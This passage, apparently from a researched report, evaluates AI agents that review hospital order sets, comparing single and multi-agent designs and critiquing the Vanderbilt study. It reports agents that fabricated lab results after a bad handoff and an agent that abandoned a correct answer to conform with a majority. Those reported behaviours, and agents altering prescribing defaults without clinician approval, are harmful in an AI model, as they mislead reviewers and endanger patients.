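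Epic has not said which functions outside agents will be able to reach, which is the main question for a hospital that wants its own order-set agents. An agent that can read order sets through a supported connection can report problems and propose changes, but to draft a change it must also be able to write to a test copy. If Epic doesn't offer write access, the hospital may have to use an agent that operates the EHR's screens as an analyst would. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, said at the same event that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run.

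None of the Oracle and Epic products described here revises order sets.

### Where agents have and have not worked

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 people in the United States about how agents were working out in health care. The researchers interviewed them by video between August and December 2025, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They chose some participants to cover developers, installers and users of such systems, and found others through referrals. They labeled passages in about 577 pages of transcripts and drew their conclusions from the patterns instead of testing a hypothesis fixed beforehand.

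Participants said agents had succeeded mainly in documentation and in administrative jobs such as billing, scheduling and prior authorization. They said decision support also worked, as long as a clinician approved the result. One participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The assistant cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, and the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

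Agents had not succeeded at diagnosing on their own, complex clinical reasoning over several steps, or intervening in emergencies. Sometimes the obstacle was organizational. Ordering a wheelchair, for example, involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms, so an agent that only fills in the forms leaves much of the work undone. Results could also be inconsistent. A professor of medicine said that, for the same patient, a system "sometimes" returned four clinical trials the patient could join and "sometimes zero."

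A doctoral student remarked that "verification is probably a bigger bottleneck than generation," which applies directly to order sets. Agents can write suggestions for a hundred order sets in an afternoon, but that doesn't increase the number of pharmacists who can check them.

The study is a useful guide to what insiders thought, but it can't show how often agents fail. Most participants came from universities, academic hospitals or technology companies, and few were frontline clinicians. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues relied on interviews and did not watch any system in use. The interviews ended before Oracle and Epic released their order-drafting tools.

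Participants did not class order-set review as either working or out of reach. It resembles the uses they classed as working because the work is routine, nobody needs an answer within the hour, and people can check the result, but the stakes are higher.

Agents have done poorly in tests of drafting single-patient orders when they have to decide what to order. Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *CAREAgent*, trained a model to read a patient's record and write complete orders, including the dose, route and frequency of each drug. They compared its output with reference orders on three sets of cases. On 1,098 cases from a hospital emergency department, about 23% of the orders it wrote matched the reference, and it found about 40% of the reference orders. On a public set that it had not seen in training, about 33% of its orders matched, and it again found about 40% of the reference orders. It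 still had the best combined score on all three sets among the eight systems tested.

An order that differs from the reference may still be right, since two good doctors may treat the same patient differently. Oracle's agent also has an easier job, because it mainly records decisions the doctor has already said aloud. Even so, these scores are far too low to let orders take effect without anyone reading them first. They provide little evidence of how well agents would review order sets.

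Trials in ordinary care could settle more of these questions, but few exist. Ardic (2026) reviewed the research on clinical agents and found mostly technical tests, prototypes and conceptual papers.

### The dispute over wider authority

A web search in December 2026 found no hospital that lets agents change prescribing defaults without a person's approval, though the search could have missed one, and a hospital might not advertise the practice. The result fits what participants told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, that clinical systems always had a person overseeing them. Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), which reposts a Becker's article, also quotes Richard Zane, chief medical and innovation officer of a Colorado health system, as saying that AI can recommend and prebuild orders "but a clinician must click 'accept.'"

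Some experts expect or want this to change. Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at UC San Diego Health, describes three generations of clinical AI in Healthmonix's *Beneath the Waterline*. In the first, a clinician verifies each suggestion before anyone acts on it. In the second, the AI acts within bounds and a clinician reviews its actions afterward. In the third, people set the rules and supervise the system as a whole. An Advocate Health executive quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *How a 69-hospital system approaches AI* expects AI to order medications or adjust doses automatically.

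In Penn LDI's *In the Loop or On the Loop*, the physician Adam Rodman argues that having a person approve each decision is not always better than having one supervise from a distance. Constant approval can erode clinicians' skills, waste their time and become impractical as the number of decisions grows.

The argument that agents produce too much for people to review is strong for a hospital ward, where an agent might draft thousands of orders a day. It is weaker for order sets, because one approval covers every later use of the template and a careful review therefore takes very little time per patient.

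The better argument for giving agents wider authority is that delay also harms patients, because the old default stays in use. To see when this should matter, consider a hypothetical case in which agents propose 100 changes, 90 good and 10 bad. Each good change prevents five wrong orders a month, and each bad one causes five a month until someone notices it after a year.

- Approval takes five months: 90 × 5 × 5 = **2,250** wrong orders while good changes wait
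- No approval: 10 × 5 × 12 = **600** wrong orders from bad changes
- Approval takes two weeks: 90 × 5 × 0.5 = **225** wrong orders while good changes wait

On these assumptions, letting the agents act alone is better than a five-month review but worse than a two-week one. The calculation overstates the benefit of human review because it assumes that reviewers stop every bad change. If they stop only half, another 300 wrong orders get through and the two-week total rises to 525, only slightly better than with no approval. The calculation also counts all wrong orders as equally serious, although a bad change that leads to overdoses could outweigh dozens of good ones that prevent unnecessary blood tests.

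A hospital that finds its updates too slow should therefore try to shorten the review before removing it. Agents can help by drafting the change and collecting the evidence for it, but they probably can't remove most of the delay. A change takes hours to build and months to release, so most of that time is likely spent waiting. To shorten the wait, the hospital would have to let reviewers decide on changes without waiting for the next committee meeting.

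## One agent or several: dividing the work

A hospital can have one agent revise an order set or split the work among several, for example by having separate agents read the list, search guidelines and check doses. Researchers have compared these approaches on diagnoses, prescriptions and dose calculations, with conflicting results. None of the comparisons below used order sets, so they are only indirect evidence about which approach a hospital should choose.

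### Four arrangements

In a fixed sequence, a program runs the same steps in the same order every time. For a knee-replacement order set, the first agent might list the orders and the patients they are meant for. A second looks up each drug in a database and marks products that are no longer sold. A third searches for guidelines, a fourth turns any differences between the guidelines and the order set into suggestions, and a fifth writes them up for the reviewer. This arrangement suits checks that every order set needs, because no agent can skip one. Some steps don't need a language model, such as finding two infusion rates on one line, which ordinary software can do.

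An orchestrator with workers is more flexible, because the orchestrator chooses the workers for each order set and gives each its own task. It might send a chemotherapy set to a worker that checks lifetime dose limits, and a children's set to one that checks doses by weight. Vanderbilt's five-role system was a variant in which the agents also saw one another's output. The arrangement suits a varied collection of order sets, but the orchestrator can choose badly. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one with seven workers, each looking for a different warning sign of a dangerous headache. The orchestrator sometimes failed to call a worker it had selected, so the researchers added ordinary code to find and run the missing ones.

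In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The debate stops when enough of them agree or after a set number of rounds. Debate best suits questions with evidence on both sides, such as whether patients should take 162 mg or 650 mg of aspirin a day after a knee replacement. It is wasted on simple factual questions, such as whether a product is still on sale.

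Agents can also answer the same question without seeing one another's answers, which a program or a final agent then combines. Suppose three agents list what is missing from the knee set and only one names apixaban. A majority vote would discard it, while keeping everything that any agent names would preserve it along with every mistaken addition. Pooling the answers therefore suits a search for omissions, where a reviewer can reject the extras. A vote is better for yes-or-no questions, such as whether two lines duplicate each other.

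### Several agents, or several fresh starts?

The largest reported advantage of using several agents comes from a study at Mount Sinai in New York. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models mixed batches of 5 to 80 tasks, which involved retrieving research abstracts, extracting details from a discharge note, or calculating a dose. Either a single agent received the whole batch and all the tools, or an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool.

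With several agents, accuracy fell from 90.6% in batches of five tasks to 65.3% in batches of 80. With one agent, it fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. These figures pool results from GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B. Many of the large single-agent batches on Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B returned no usable answer, which probably lowered the pooled single-agent figure. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-4.1-mini, where both arrangements scored 96% on batches of five, but on batches of 80 several agents scored 91.4% and one agent scored 33.9%.

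The experiment doesn't show that hospitals need teams of agents. The single agent had to handle all 80 tasks in one long conversation, with earlier tasks and tool results accumulating in its context, while each worker saw only one task. A hospital could get the same separation from one agent and a short program that starts a new conversation for each task. Klang and colleagues did not test this, but they attribute the gain to shielding each worker from irrelevant text, and separate conversations with a single agent would provide the same shielding.

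The orchestrator may even have reduced accuracy. A worker that sees only one task should do equally well whether the batch holds five tasks or 80, yet pooled accuracy with the workers fell by 25 points. The losses presumably happened when the orchestrator, running on one of the weaker models, handed out the tasks or merged the replies, whereas a simple program would not lose track of 80 items.

In the headache study, Wu and colleagues tested five fairly small open models on 90 published cases. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed warning signs and false alarms. When each worker got only a plain question, such as whether the patient had a thunderclap headache, the team of agents did worse than a single agent with four of the five models. When each worker also got written criteria from clinical guidelines, the team beat a single agent given the same criteria with all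 five. With Qwen-30B, for example, the score rose from 0.495 to 0.605.

The single model had to apply the criteria for all seven warning signs at once, and it did slightly worse with them than without them. Asking it seven separate questions, each with its own criteria, might have closed much of the gap with the team, but the study did not test this. When both the single model and the team had the criteria, the largest model gained the most from the team, and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two smallest, gained almost nothing. These results do not support the researchers' claim that smaller models gained the most.

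For order sets, both studies suggest giving the model one small job at a time, with the hospital's own rules for that job. An instruction to check the blood thinners, for example, would probably work better if it included the hospital's rules on dose, timing and kidney function. But some errors are visible only across the whole order set. An agent that sees one section at a time would not notice if the two copies of Houston's clot-prevention block disagreed. Catching such errors would require a separate pass over a short summary of the full set.

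### What gets lost between agents

Splitting a job into steps creates more places for it to go wrong. Suppose a fixed sequence has five steps and each is right 97% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the whole sequence is right this often:

- 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = **0.859, or about 86%**

Across Vanderbilt's 1,496 order sets, that would leave about 210 with an error somewhere. The real number could be lower, because a later agent may catch some of these errors, or higher, because an agent that receives bad input may do more damage than one working from scratch. The same calculation applies to a single agent that goes through the same five steps, but that agent can still see everything it read at the start, while each agent in a team may see only what the previous one passed on.

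*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage a bad handoff between agents can do. The researchers used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with appendicitis or one of three other abdominal diseases. One agent ordered tests, a second labeled the lab results as high, normal or low, and a third named the disease. The researchers tried eight models in each job and built a team from the best one for each: GPT-4o for ordering tests, GPT-4.1 for labeling results and Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosis.

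On 1,190 new cases, this team of the best components was right 67.7% of the time. Another team, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two jobs and GPT-4o for the diagnosis, was right 77.4% of the time. The best single model doing all the jobs was right 75.6% of the time.

Part of the trouble was how the researchers had picked the best models. Their score for ordering tests rewarded a model for covering the guidelines with few tests, and GPT-4o sometimes stopped before it had gathered enough information. Gemini, which had done well when it gathered its own information, then tried to order the missing tests, which was not its role in this team, and made up the results. This happened in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the better team.

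The 77.4% figure is a little inflated because it comes from the best of 25 other teams on the same cases, and the top score among that many is usually partly luck. That team beat the best single model by less than two percentage points. Across all pairings of a team with a single model, the team made the better diagnosis only 52.9% of the time. But bad luck does not explain the failure of the supposedly best team, since only two of the other 25 did worse.

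The same thing could happen between an agent that searches for evidence and one that drafts suggestions. If the first finds no guideline on aspirin but the second has instructions to cite one, the second may invent a citation. Agents must therefore be allowed to report "nothing found" at every step, and the program should stop or call a person when one does. Later agents may also spot earlier mistakes if they receive the original order set and the full text of any guideline instead of another agent's summary. Handoffs can also spread deliberate attacks.

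### When a second checker helps

Many proposals for teams of agents include one that checks the others' work. How much this checker adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the others. Suppose a hospital's order sets contain 1,000 wrong doses, and each of two checkers misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, about 10 wrong doses get past both checkers, but if they miss the same ones, 100 do.

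- The first checker misses 1,000 × 0.10 = 100
- If the second misses errors independently, 100 × 0.10 = **10 remain, or 1%**
- If the second misses the same ones, **100 remain, or 10%**

Two copies of one model reading the same documents will probably come closer to the second result. If the model learned an outdated dose in training, changing one copy's job title to "pharmacist" won't correct it. A different model may do better, and a check that works in another way, such as looking up the dose in a drug database, should do better still. To tell which case it is in, a hospital has to give the second checker the errors that the first one missed and count how many it finds. Each checker's overall miss rate isn't enough to show this.

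A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of correct lines, one will flag 50 of every 1,000 correct lines, and two independent checkers will together flag about 98, all of which a person has to read.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the most up-to-date comparison of single models with teams. The researchers revised it in 2026 to cover models up to GPT-5.5. They took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could severely harm a patient. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

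The NOHARM study tested three kinds of team: a model reviewing its own answer, a second model revising the first one's answer, and a final model merging several independent answers. Teams did not always help. Review by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points better than self-review on a measure that gives severe errors more weight. But the choice of model for the final review mattered more than whether the models differed, and a weak final model can remove what a stronger one got right.

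An earlier version of NOHARM put more emphasis on using different models. Its best team combined an open model, a commercial one and a medical tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation. This seems to conflict with the abdominal study, in which teams of three different models tended to do worse, though the difference was not statistically conclusive. But in NOHARM every agent received the whole question and the full text of the earlier answers, while in the abdominal study the last agent depended on another model to gather the facts. Mixing models is probably useful for checking a finished answer and riskier when one model relies on another for information.

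In NOHARM, asking for complete recommendations also raised the scores of general-purpose models, and the retrieval-augmented medical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. Better instructions and better sources are simpler changes than adding another agent, so they may be worth trying first, especially since a missing order is as much of a concern in an order set as in a consultation.

Ling, Lu and Chen (2026), in *PRISMATIC*, make a stronger claim for a dedicated checker. Their team of agents writes prescriptions for patients with several chronic diseases. One agent proposes a list of drugs, a second checks it for dangerous combinations and doses, and a third looks for gaps and duplicates. Another agent then accepts the list or sends it back for correction. With GPT-4o in every role, 98.2% of the prescriptions were free of known drug interactions, compared with 79.0% without the safety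 checker.

Removing the checker lowered the team's score by 19 points, to below that of a single GPT-4o, which scored 89.1% with a plain request and 94.9% with the best prompt. Because the team was designed around the checker, this drop does not show how well a simpler system would work. Comparing the full team with the best-prompted single model is fairer and still favors the team, 98.2% to 94.9%, but the team had also learned from the correct prescriptions in earlier cases and the single models had not. The test counted known drug interactions, so a hospital could run the same check with an ordinary drug-interaction database.

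Ling and colleagues also say that their system exactly matched the real prescription more than twice as often as the next best system, but the rates they report are 13.6% and 9.9%, a ratio of about 1.4.

### Debate and groupthink

Lee, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes*, tested a debate among agents on 420 hospital notes. The notes did not name the diagnosis, and the system had to decide whether each patient had heart failure, acute kidney injury or sepsis. A manager agent picked five medical specialties and assigned one to each of five agents, which first answered separately. If at least four agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise they read one another's reasoning and voted again, for up to three rounds. If they still disagreed, the manager could assemble a new team up to twice, and after that it decided by itself.

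The team did only slightly better than a single agent. Its average F1 score was 0.502, compared with 0.493 for the single agent, and it got 900 of 1,260 individual judgments right, compared with 894. Every agent ran on the same model, Llama-3-70B, which may explain why they so rarely disagreed. The average debate lasted between 1.06 and 1.21 rounds, so in most cases the five agents voted without debating.

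When the agents did argue, their answers could get better or worse. In one case, the patient's creatinine, a blood marker that rises when the kidneys fail, had risen from 1.3 to 1.4. The agent playing a nephrologist first diagnosed kidney injury, then corrected itself after another agent pointed out that the diagnosis requires a rise of at least 0.3. In another case, creatinine had fallen from 1.3 to 1.0, and the agent playing a cardiologist correctly saw no kidney injury. After reading the others' answers, it switched to the wrong answer "to align with the majority opinion," which Lee and colleagues call groupthink.

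The agent changed its answer because of a specific rule in the first case, and largely because it was outnumbered in the second. A debate about order sets could allow an agent to change its vote only if it cites a fact or guideline it had not considered. The reviewer should also see the agents' first answers, because a unanimous final answer may hide a correct objection.

Medication conflicts seem well suited to debate between agents, since treating one disease can make another worse. *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three approaches on four difficult cases, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Small. In the first, a model wrote a treatment plan directly. In the second, one agent set out the goals of treatment, matched the patient's drugs to them and looked for conflicts before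 writing the plan. The third added specialist agents, which discussed any conflicts that the initial agent could not settle alone.

The single agent that worked in steps did about as well as the team. In one case, a patient on warfarin had been given an antibiotic that interacts with it. Both the single agent and the team switched to a suitable antibiotic, while the models that wrote a plan straight away left the interaction in place. The team did better in some places, such as the case of a patient who needed surgery soon after receiving a heart stent. The Mistral-Small team found 5.5 of the 6 recommended actions in that case (a partly correct action counts as half), and the single agent found 3. Four cases are too few to tell whether the difference was more than chance.

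An earlier design in the same study called in all the specialists at the start, had each write its own treatment plan, and merged the plans. The merged plan often included unnecessary drugs, which created new conflicts. Agents reviewing an order set could easily cause the same problem if a cardiology agent, a kidney agent and a pain agent each added a few reasonable orders to a list that is already too long. Calling in a specialist agent only for a specific conflict avoids much of this.

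### What the extra work costs

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared agent systems with plain language models. The main agent system was OpenManus, which works through a problem in repeated steps and can browse the web, run code and edit files. It ran on Meta's Llama-4, so the fairest comparison is with Llama-4 alone. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and vendors usually charge by the token.

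| Test | Llama-4 alone | With OpenManus | Tokens per case, alone | Tokens per case, with OpenManus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations, standard version | 51.4% | 48.1% | 14,576 | 92,954 |
| Simulated consultations, with medical instructions and more use of tools | 51.4% | 60.3% | 14,576 | 168,957 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 276 | 29,150 |

Only the gain on the multiple-choice questions was statistically significant. On those questions, GPT-4.1 by itself scored 28.8% with about 270 tokens per question, so switching to a different model would have given most of the improvement with roughly a hundredth of the tokens. Manus, a commercial system with separate planning, executing and verifying stages, scored 16.1% on the same questions. These comparisons combine the effects of tools, repeated steps and dividing the work, so they can't show how much an extra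 agent contributes.

The cost of tokens matters less for order sets than it would on a busy ward. Reviewing all 1,496 of Vanderbilt's order sets at 168,957 tokens each would take about 253 million tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million, that would cost around $1,260, or about $110 with the plain model's token use. An order set may need more tokens than a simulated consultation, but the cost would still be small next to that of the pharmacists' time. The more serious drawbacks of an extra agent are the work of writing and testing its instructions and the difficulty of finding out which agent caused a mistake.

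### When to add an agent

A hospital should start with one agent, started fresh for each order set, and give it written criteria, current guidelines and access to a drug database. The hospital should then test the agent on order sets with known errors and sort the agent's mistakes by type. If the agent misses drug interactions, a database check may be enough. If it loses track of long lists, shorter tasks may help. A stronger model is also worth trying, because replacing a model is easier than coordinating two agents.

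If one type of mistake persists, another agent may be justified, but only if it differs from the first in more than its assigned role. For example, it could use a different source or model, or see the finished draft without the reasoning behind it. The test also has to cover the whole system, since the abdominal study showed that components that work well individually can work badly together.

An agent that corrects errors can also introduce new ones. If 14 of 100 finished reviews contain an error, as in the five-step example, a checker that fixes half of them repairs 7. If it also introduces errors into 5% of the 86 good reviews, or about 4, the net gain is 3. At 10%, it spoils about 9, and more reviews contain errors than before the check.

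An agent is worth adding only if it fixes more serious errors than it introduces on order sets not used to design the system, and if a fresh model call, a better source or ordinary software cannot do the same job.

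## A worked case: the Vanderbilt order-set system

The Vanderbilt study is the best direct evidence on agents that revise order sets, because physicians judged 735 of the system's suggestions one at a time. But the group never compared its team of agents with a single agent, so the study can't show whether dividing the work helped. Liu and colleagues did the study in 2024 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed, on a Microsoft cloud service approved for patient data.

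### One order set, five agents

One of the order sets was "Total knee arthroplasty postoperative focused orders", Vanderbilt's list for patients who have just had a knee replaced. Judging by the job Liu and colleagues gave each agent, the agents' conversation about it probably went roughly as follows.

The manager agent first calls the content critic, which infers the condition and setting from the order set's title, here recovery after knee surgery. It then checks the orders for outdated or misplaced items and missing drugs. If a line names only a category, such as "pain medications", the critic lists specific drugs. It relies only on what GPT-4o learned in training, so it could propose apixaban at this stage without looking anything up.

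The dynamic search agent then searches PubMed, a public index of medical research, for articles and guidelines relevant to the order set, and saves the full texts in a folder.

The knowledge retrieval agent searches that folder and a large standing collection of medical texts. Software has already converted each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the agent's query in the same way and returns the five documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. For the knee set, these might cover preventing clots after joint surgery. The system uses the documents to check and add to the critic's ideas.

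Next, the medication verification agent checks apixaban's drug class and whether it is still on sale. The suggestion summarizer then merges everything into one list and scores each suggestion for confidence and importance.

For the knee set, the list included "Add Apixaban (Eliquis) as an alternative anticoagulant option." The rationale was that apixaban is well tolerated and can replace other anticoagulants (anti-clotting drugs) after surgery. The Vanderbilt group thought the suggestion was good enough to file a ticket for the change.

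An analyst would need much more detail to build this line. Houston's apixaban line has a dose, a frequency and a start date, and it is unticked. The Vanderbilt suggestion leaves all four choices open, so a surgeon and a pharmacist would have to make them. Its rationale cites no guideline or article, and neither do the other five suggestions that Liu and colleagues print as examples. Liu and colleagues did not test whether a reviewer could trace a suggestion to its source.

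Running the agents on one order set cost between $0.29 and $0.58, depending on how complex the set was and how many turns the agents took.

### What the agents could look up

The standing collection held about 51.6 million words from five sources.

| Source | Contents | Size | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatPearls | Articles on diseases, drugs and procedures | 9,378 articles | 50.9 million |
| Journal Watch, General Medicine | Summaries of new research, January 2022 to July 2024 | 1,275 articles | 341,000 |
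| *Pocket Medicine* | A handbook of internal medicine | 522 pages | 134,000 |
| Vanderbilt's residency handbook | The hospital's own guide for internal medicine residents | 869 pages | 125,000 |
| Journal Watch, Guideline Watch | Summaries of new guidelines, January 2022 to July 2024 | 90 articles | 43,000 |

StatPearls accounts for nearly 99% of the words, and Guideline Watch, the source most likely to show that a recommendation has changed, for less than 0.1%. A search by similarity of meaning does not favor newer documents without an added rule, and Liu and colleagues mention no such rule. A short summary of a new guideline therefore has to rank in the top five against thousands of longer articles. The edition of *Pocket Medicine* dates from 2019, so a search for current practice could also return advice that was already five years old.

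Three of the smaller sources cover internal or general medicine, so they probably help more with a hospital admission set than with a surgical one. For the knee set, the agents would have had to rely mostly on StatPearls and the PubMed search results.

The collection also had no list of the drugs Vanderbilt stocks and no record of why a department included a particular line in its order set. A pharmacist or clinical owner reviewing the set would usually know these things or know whom to ask.

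### A test with planted errors

While developing the system, the group planted two errors in each of 45 Vanderbilt order sets by removing one correct drug and adding one unrelated drug. The agents proposed fixes for 79 of the 90 errors (88%), restoring 41 of the 45 missing drugs (91%) and removing 38 of the 45 unrelated ones (84%).

The researchers ran the agents on 45 order sets, read the output, changed the instructions and ran the agents again. The 88% figure comes from those same 45 sets, so the agents would probably have found fewer errors in order sets that weren't used to write the instructions.

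The planted errors were also fairly easy to spot, because a drug unrelated to the patient's condition stands out far more than one that was standard treatment five years ago. Even so, the agents left seven of the 45 unrelated drugs in place after all the adjustments.

More importantly, the group planted no wrong doses, wrong durations or wrongly ticked boxes, although defaults seem to affect prescribing more than listing a drug does. The development test checked only whether a drug was on the list. A system could score 100% on it and still miss a default aspirin dose in a knee-replacement set that is four times what was intended.

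### What three physicians thought of 96 suggestions

For the first proper evaluation, Liu and colleagues chose nine of Vanderbilt's most heavily used order sets. The agents produced 96 suggestions, with a median of 10 per set. Three physicians certified by Epic to build order sets rated each suggestion from 1 to 5 on four measures. They also marked whether it was redundant and whether the model had made it up (a hallucination).

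| Measure | Suggestions scoring 4 or 5 | Median number per order set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 5 |
| Usefulness | 19% | 2 |
| Feasibility | 16% | 1 |
| Direct impact | 12% | 1 |

The physicians marked 11% of the suggestions as redundant and none as hallucinations. But nearly half of the suggestions scored below 4 for accuracy, so a suggestion could be doubtful or partly wrong without counting as a hallucination.

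Finding no invented claims in 96 suggestions also does not rule out a small but important rate. When an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3 ÷ 96, or about 3%. Across all of Vanderbilt's order sets, a 3% rate would mean more than 450 invented claims. The limit may be somewhat higher, because suggestions for the same order set are not fully independent.

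Liu and colleagues think the agents' use of retrieved documents probably helped prevent hallucinations. This is plausible, but they did not test it by running the system without retrieval.

The physicians often disagreed. In 44 cases, one gave a score of 4 and another gave a 2, a gap large enough to separate a suggestion worth pursuing from one worth deleting. These cases span all four measures and make up about 11% of the 384 pairs of scores from those two physicians. All three physicians are also among the study's authors, which may have made them more lenient, although a usefulness rate of 19% hardly suggests it. A fairer test would have mixed in suggestions from pharmacists without telling the raters the source of each one.

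### Why a correct suggestion can be useless

More than half of the suggestions were accurate but fewer than a fifth were useful, and the examples help to explain the gap.

The apixaban suggestion scored 4 for usefulness. It names one drug and one order set, it agrees with current evidence, and it would save clinicians from ordering apixaban separately.

For the adult hemodialysis set, the agents questioned a sodium bicarbonate injection listed for blood pressure support. They correctly noted that doctors normally use it when a patient's blood is too acidic. But they suggested that the reviewer "evaluate the necessity" of the injection, which leaves the reviewer to research whether it is needed. The dialysis team may have had a reason for the line, in which case it should stay. Someone may have typed the wrong purpose beside a drug that patients do need, or the line may be a leftover that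 nobody has used in years. The suggestion scored 3, below the study's threshold for usefulness, but Liu and colleagues include it in their table of useful examples.

The agents also proposed adding a baseline panel of blood tests to the behavioral health admission orders. These tests are reasonable for many patients entering a psychiatric ward, but the suggestion got a low score because the reviewer found it ambiguous and could not tell whether it fit how clinicians used the order set. For instance, it would duplicate tests if the emergency department had already run them.

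Sometimes a poor suggestion led to a better one. For patients attending a clinic after a lung transplant, the agents suggested metformin or insulin to manage diabetes, which can develop after a transplant. One physician thought metformin might not directly apply there, but the suggestion raised the question of whether the set should include glycated hemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. A count of useful suggestions can miss this kind of benefit.

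Other suggestions were useful but incomplete. For the neurology admission set, the agents recommended considering a cholesterol panel "for patients at risk for stroke or cardiovascular disease", a suggestion that scored 4. But a template can't limit an order to at-risk patients unless someone builds a rule for it. Without one, a reviewer has to decide whether to preselect the test for everyone or only list it, and the two options could lead to very different numbers of tests.

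Liu and colleagues attribute the low rate of useful suggestions partly to missing clinical context and partly to their choice to accept a long list rather than risk leaving out something valuable. Heavily used order sets had also been through several rounds of manual revision, so there was less left to fix.

A newer model would probably make fewer medical mistakes and write clearer suggestions, but it still couldn't know that the emergency department draws the blood first unless someone told it. A hospital copying this system should therefore give the agents a short note with each order set on who uses it, when in the patient's stay they use it, and which other order sets they usually open with it.

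### One physician and 639 more suggestions

In the second evaluation, the agents produced 639 suggestions for another 62 order sets. One physician reviewed them all and marked 122 as useful, again 19% (95% confidence interval 16% to 22%).

The useful suggestions were unevenly spread. The median order set had two, but four sets had five and eight had four. Those 12 sets, out of 62, accounted for over 40% of the total. Ten sets had none, and it is impossible to tell whether they were already in good shape or the agents overlooked their problems.

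The two evaluations measured usefulness differently, so their matching 19% figures are less reassuring than they appear. The first used three raters and a five-point scale, while the second used a yes-or-no judgment by one physician, who had also been one of the three raters. Given how often those three disagreed, another reader could easily have picked a different set of 122.

One of the 122 useful suggestions was to add acetaminophen to an order set for chronic low back pain, because it is often a first-line painkiller. The drug is familiar, and a clinician who wanted it could have ordered it in seconds without the order set. A suggestion counted as useful in this study may therefore be a modest convenience, and the count of 122 does not separate conveniences from corrections that would protect a patient.

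### Comparing suggestions with past orders

Liu and colleagues also checked the 96 suggestions from the first evaluation against what clinicians had actually ordered in 2024. For each order set, they counted how often each order appeared in the hospital visits where clinicians had used the set. A suggestion to add an item counted as a match if the item was above the 75th percentile, meaning among the most frequent quarter of orders, and a suggestion to remove an item counted if it was below the 25th percentile.

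By this measure, 44 of the 96 suggestions (46%) matched past practice. Items chosen at random from the orders would fall in the relevant quarter about 25% of the time, giving about 24 matches, so the agents did better than chance.

The group then varied the cutoffs, but the resulting counts are inconsistent. With the stricter 10th and 90th percentiles, 18 suggestions matched. With the looser 30th and 70th, 39 matched, fewer than the 44 at the original 25th and 75th. Loosening the cutoffs can't remove matches, because any order above the 75th percentile is also above the 70th, and any order below the 25th is also below the 30th. Either one of the figures is wrong or something else changed between the two analyses, and the article's main text does not explain which. The 46% should carry little weight until this discrepancy is resolved.

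Even if the numbers are right, the method has a deeper problem because it judges suggestions against current practice. Hospitals revise order sets partly because practice has fallen behind the evidence. A suggestion based on a new guideline will fail if clinicians have not yet adopted the guideline, while a suggestion to add an unnecessary test will pass if everybody orders it. Defaults also distort the counts. At the hospital that preselected a platelet count after transfusions, a suggestion to untick that order would have appeared to contradict clinical practice, although the default had created most of that practice.

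Past orders can still show where an order set doesn't suit its users. Stanford Health Care describes a study of 11,762 order-set items that looked for four signs of a poor fit. Two resemble Vanderbilt's measures, with clinicians rarely ordering an item in the set or often ordering something separately because the set lacks it. Simple frequency counts would miss the other two. In one, clinicians order a drug from the set and quickly cancel it, which may point to an unwanted default. In the other, they order an item separately even though the set contains it, perhaps because they couldn't find it.

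### The usefulness filter

Because four out of five suggestions were not useful, the group tried to remove some before a physician saw them. It used a separate copy of GPT-4o as a judge to score each of the 639 suggestions for usefulness. At first the judge's scores had no detectable relationship with the physician's verdicts. The group then added the 96 suggestions from the first evaluation, along with the physicians' ratings and comments, to the judge's instructions and had it score the 639 again.

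This helped. The group measured agreement between the judge and the physician with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With the examples, kappa between the judge and the physician rose from 0.06 to 0.41, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the judge, like the physician, called 19% of suggestions useful, the physician would agree with about 52% of the judge's "useful" ratings, up from about 24% without the examples.

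- Agreement by chance: 0.19 × 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.69
- At a kappa of 0.06: 0.69 + 0.06 × 0.31 = **71% agreement**
- At a kappa of 0.41: 0.69 + 0.41 × 0.31 = **82% agreement**

Because so few suggestions were useful, a judge that called all of them useless would agree with the physician 81% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. On the same assumption, a judge with a kappa of 0.41 would pick out only about half of the useful suggestions, so letting it make the final decision would be a mistake.

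The group used the judge's score more cautiously. It fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns the score into a probability that the physician would call the suggestion useful:

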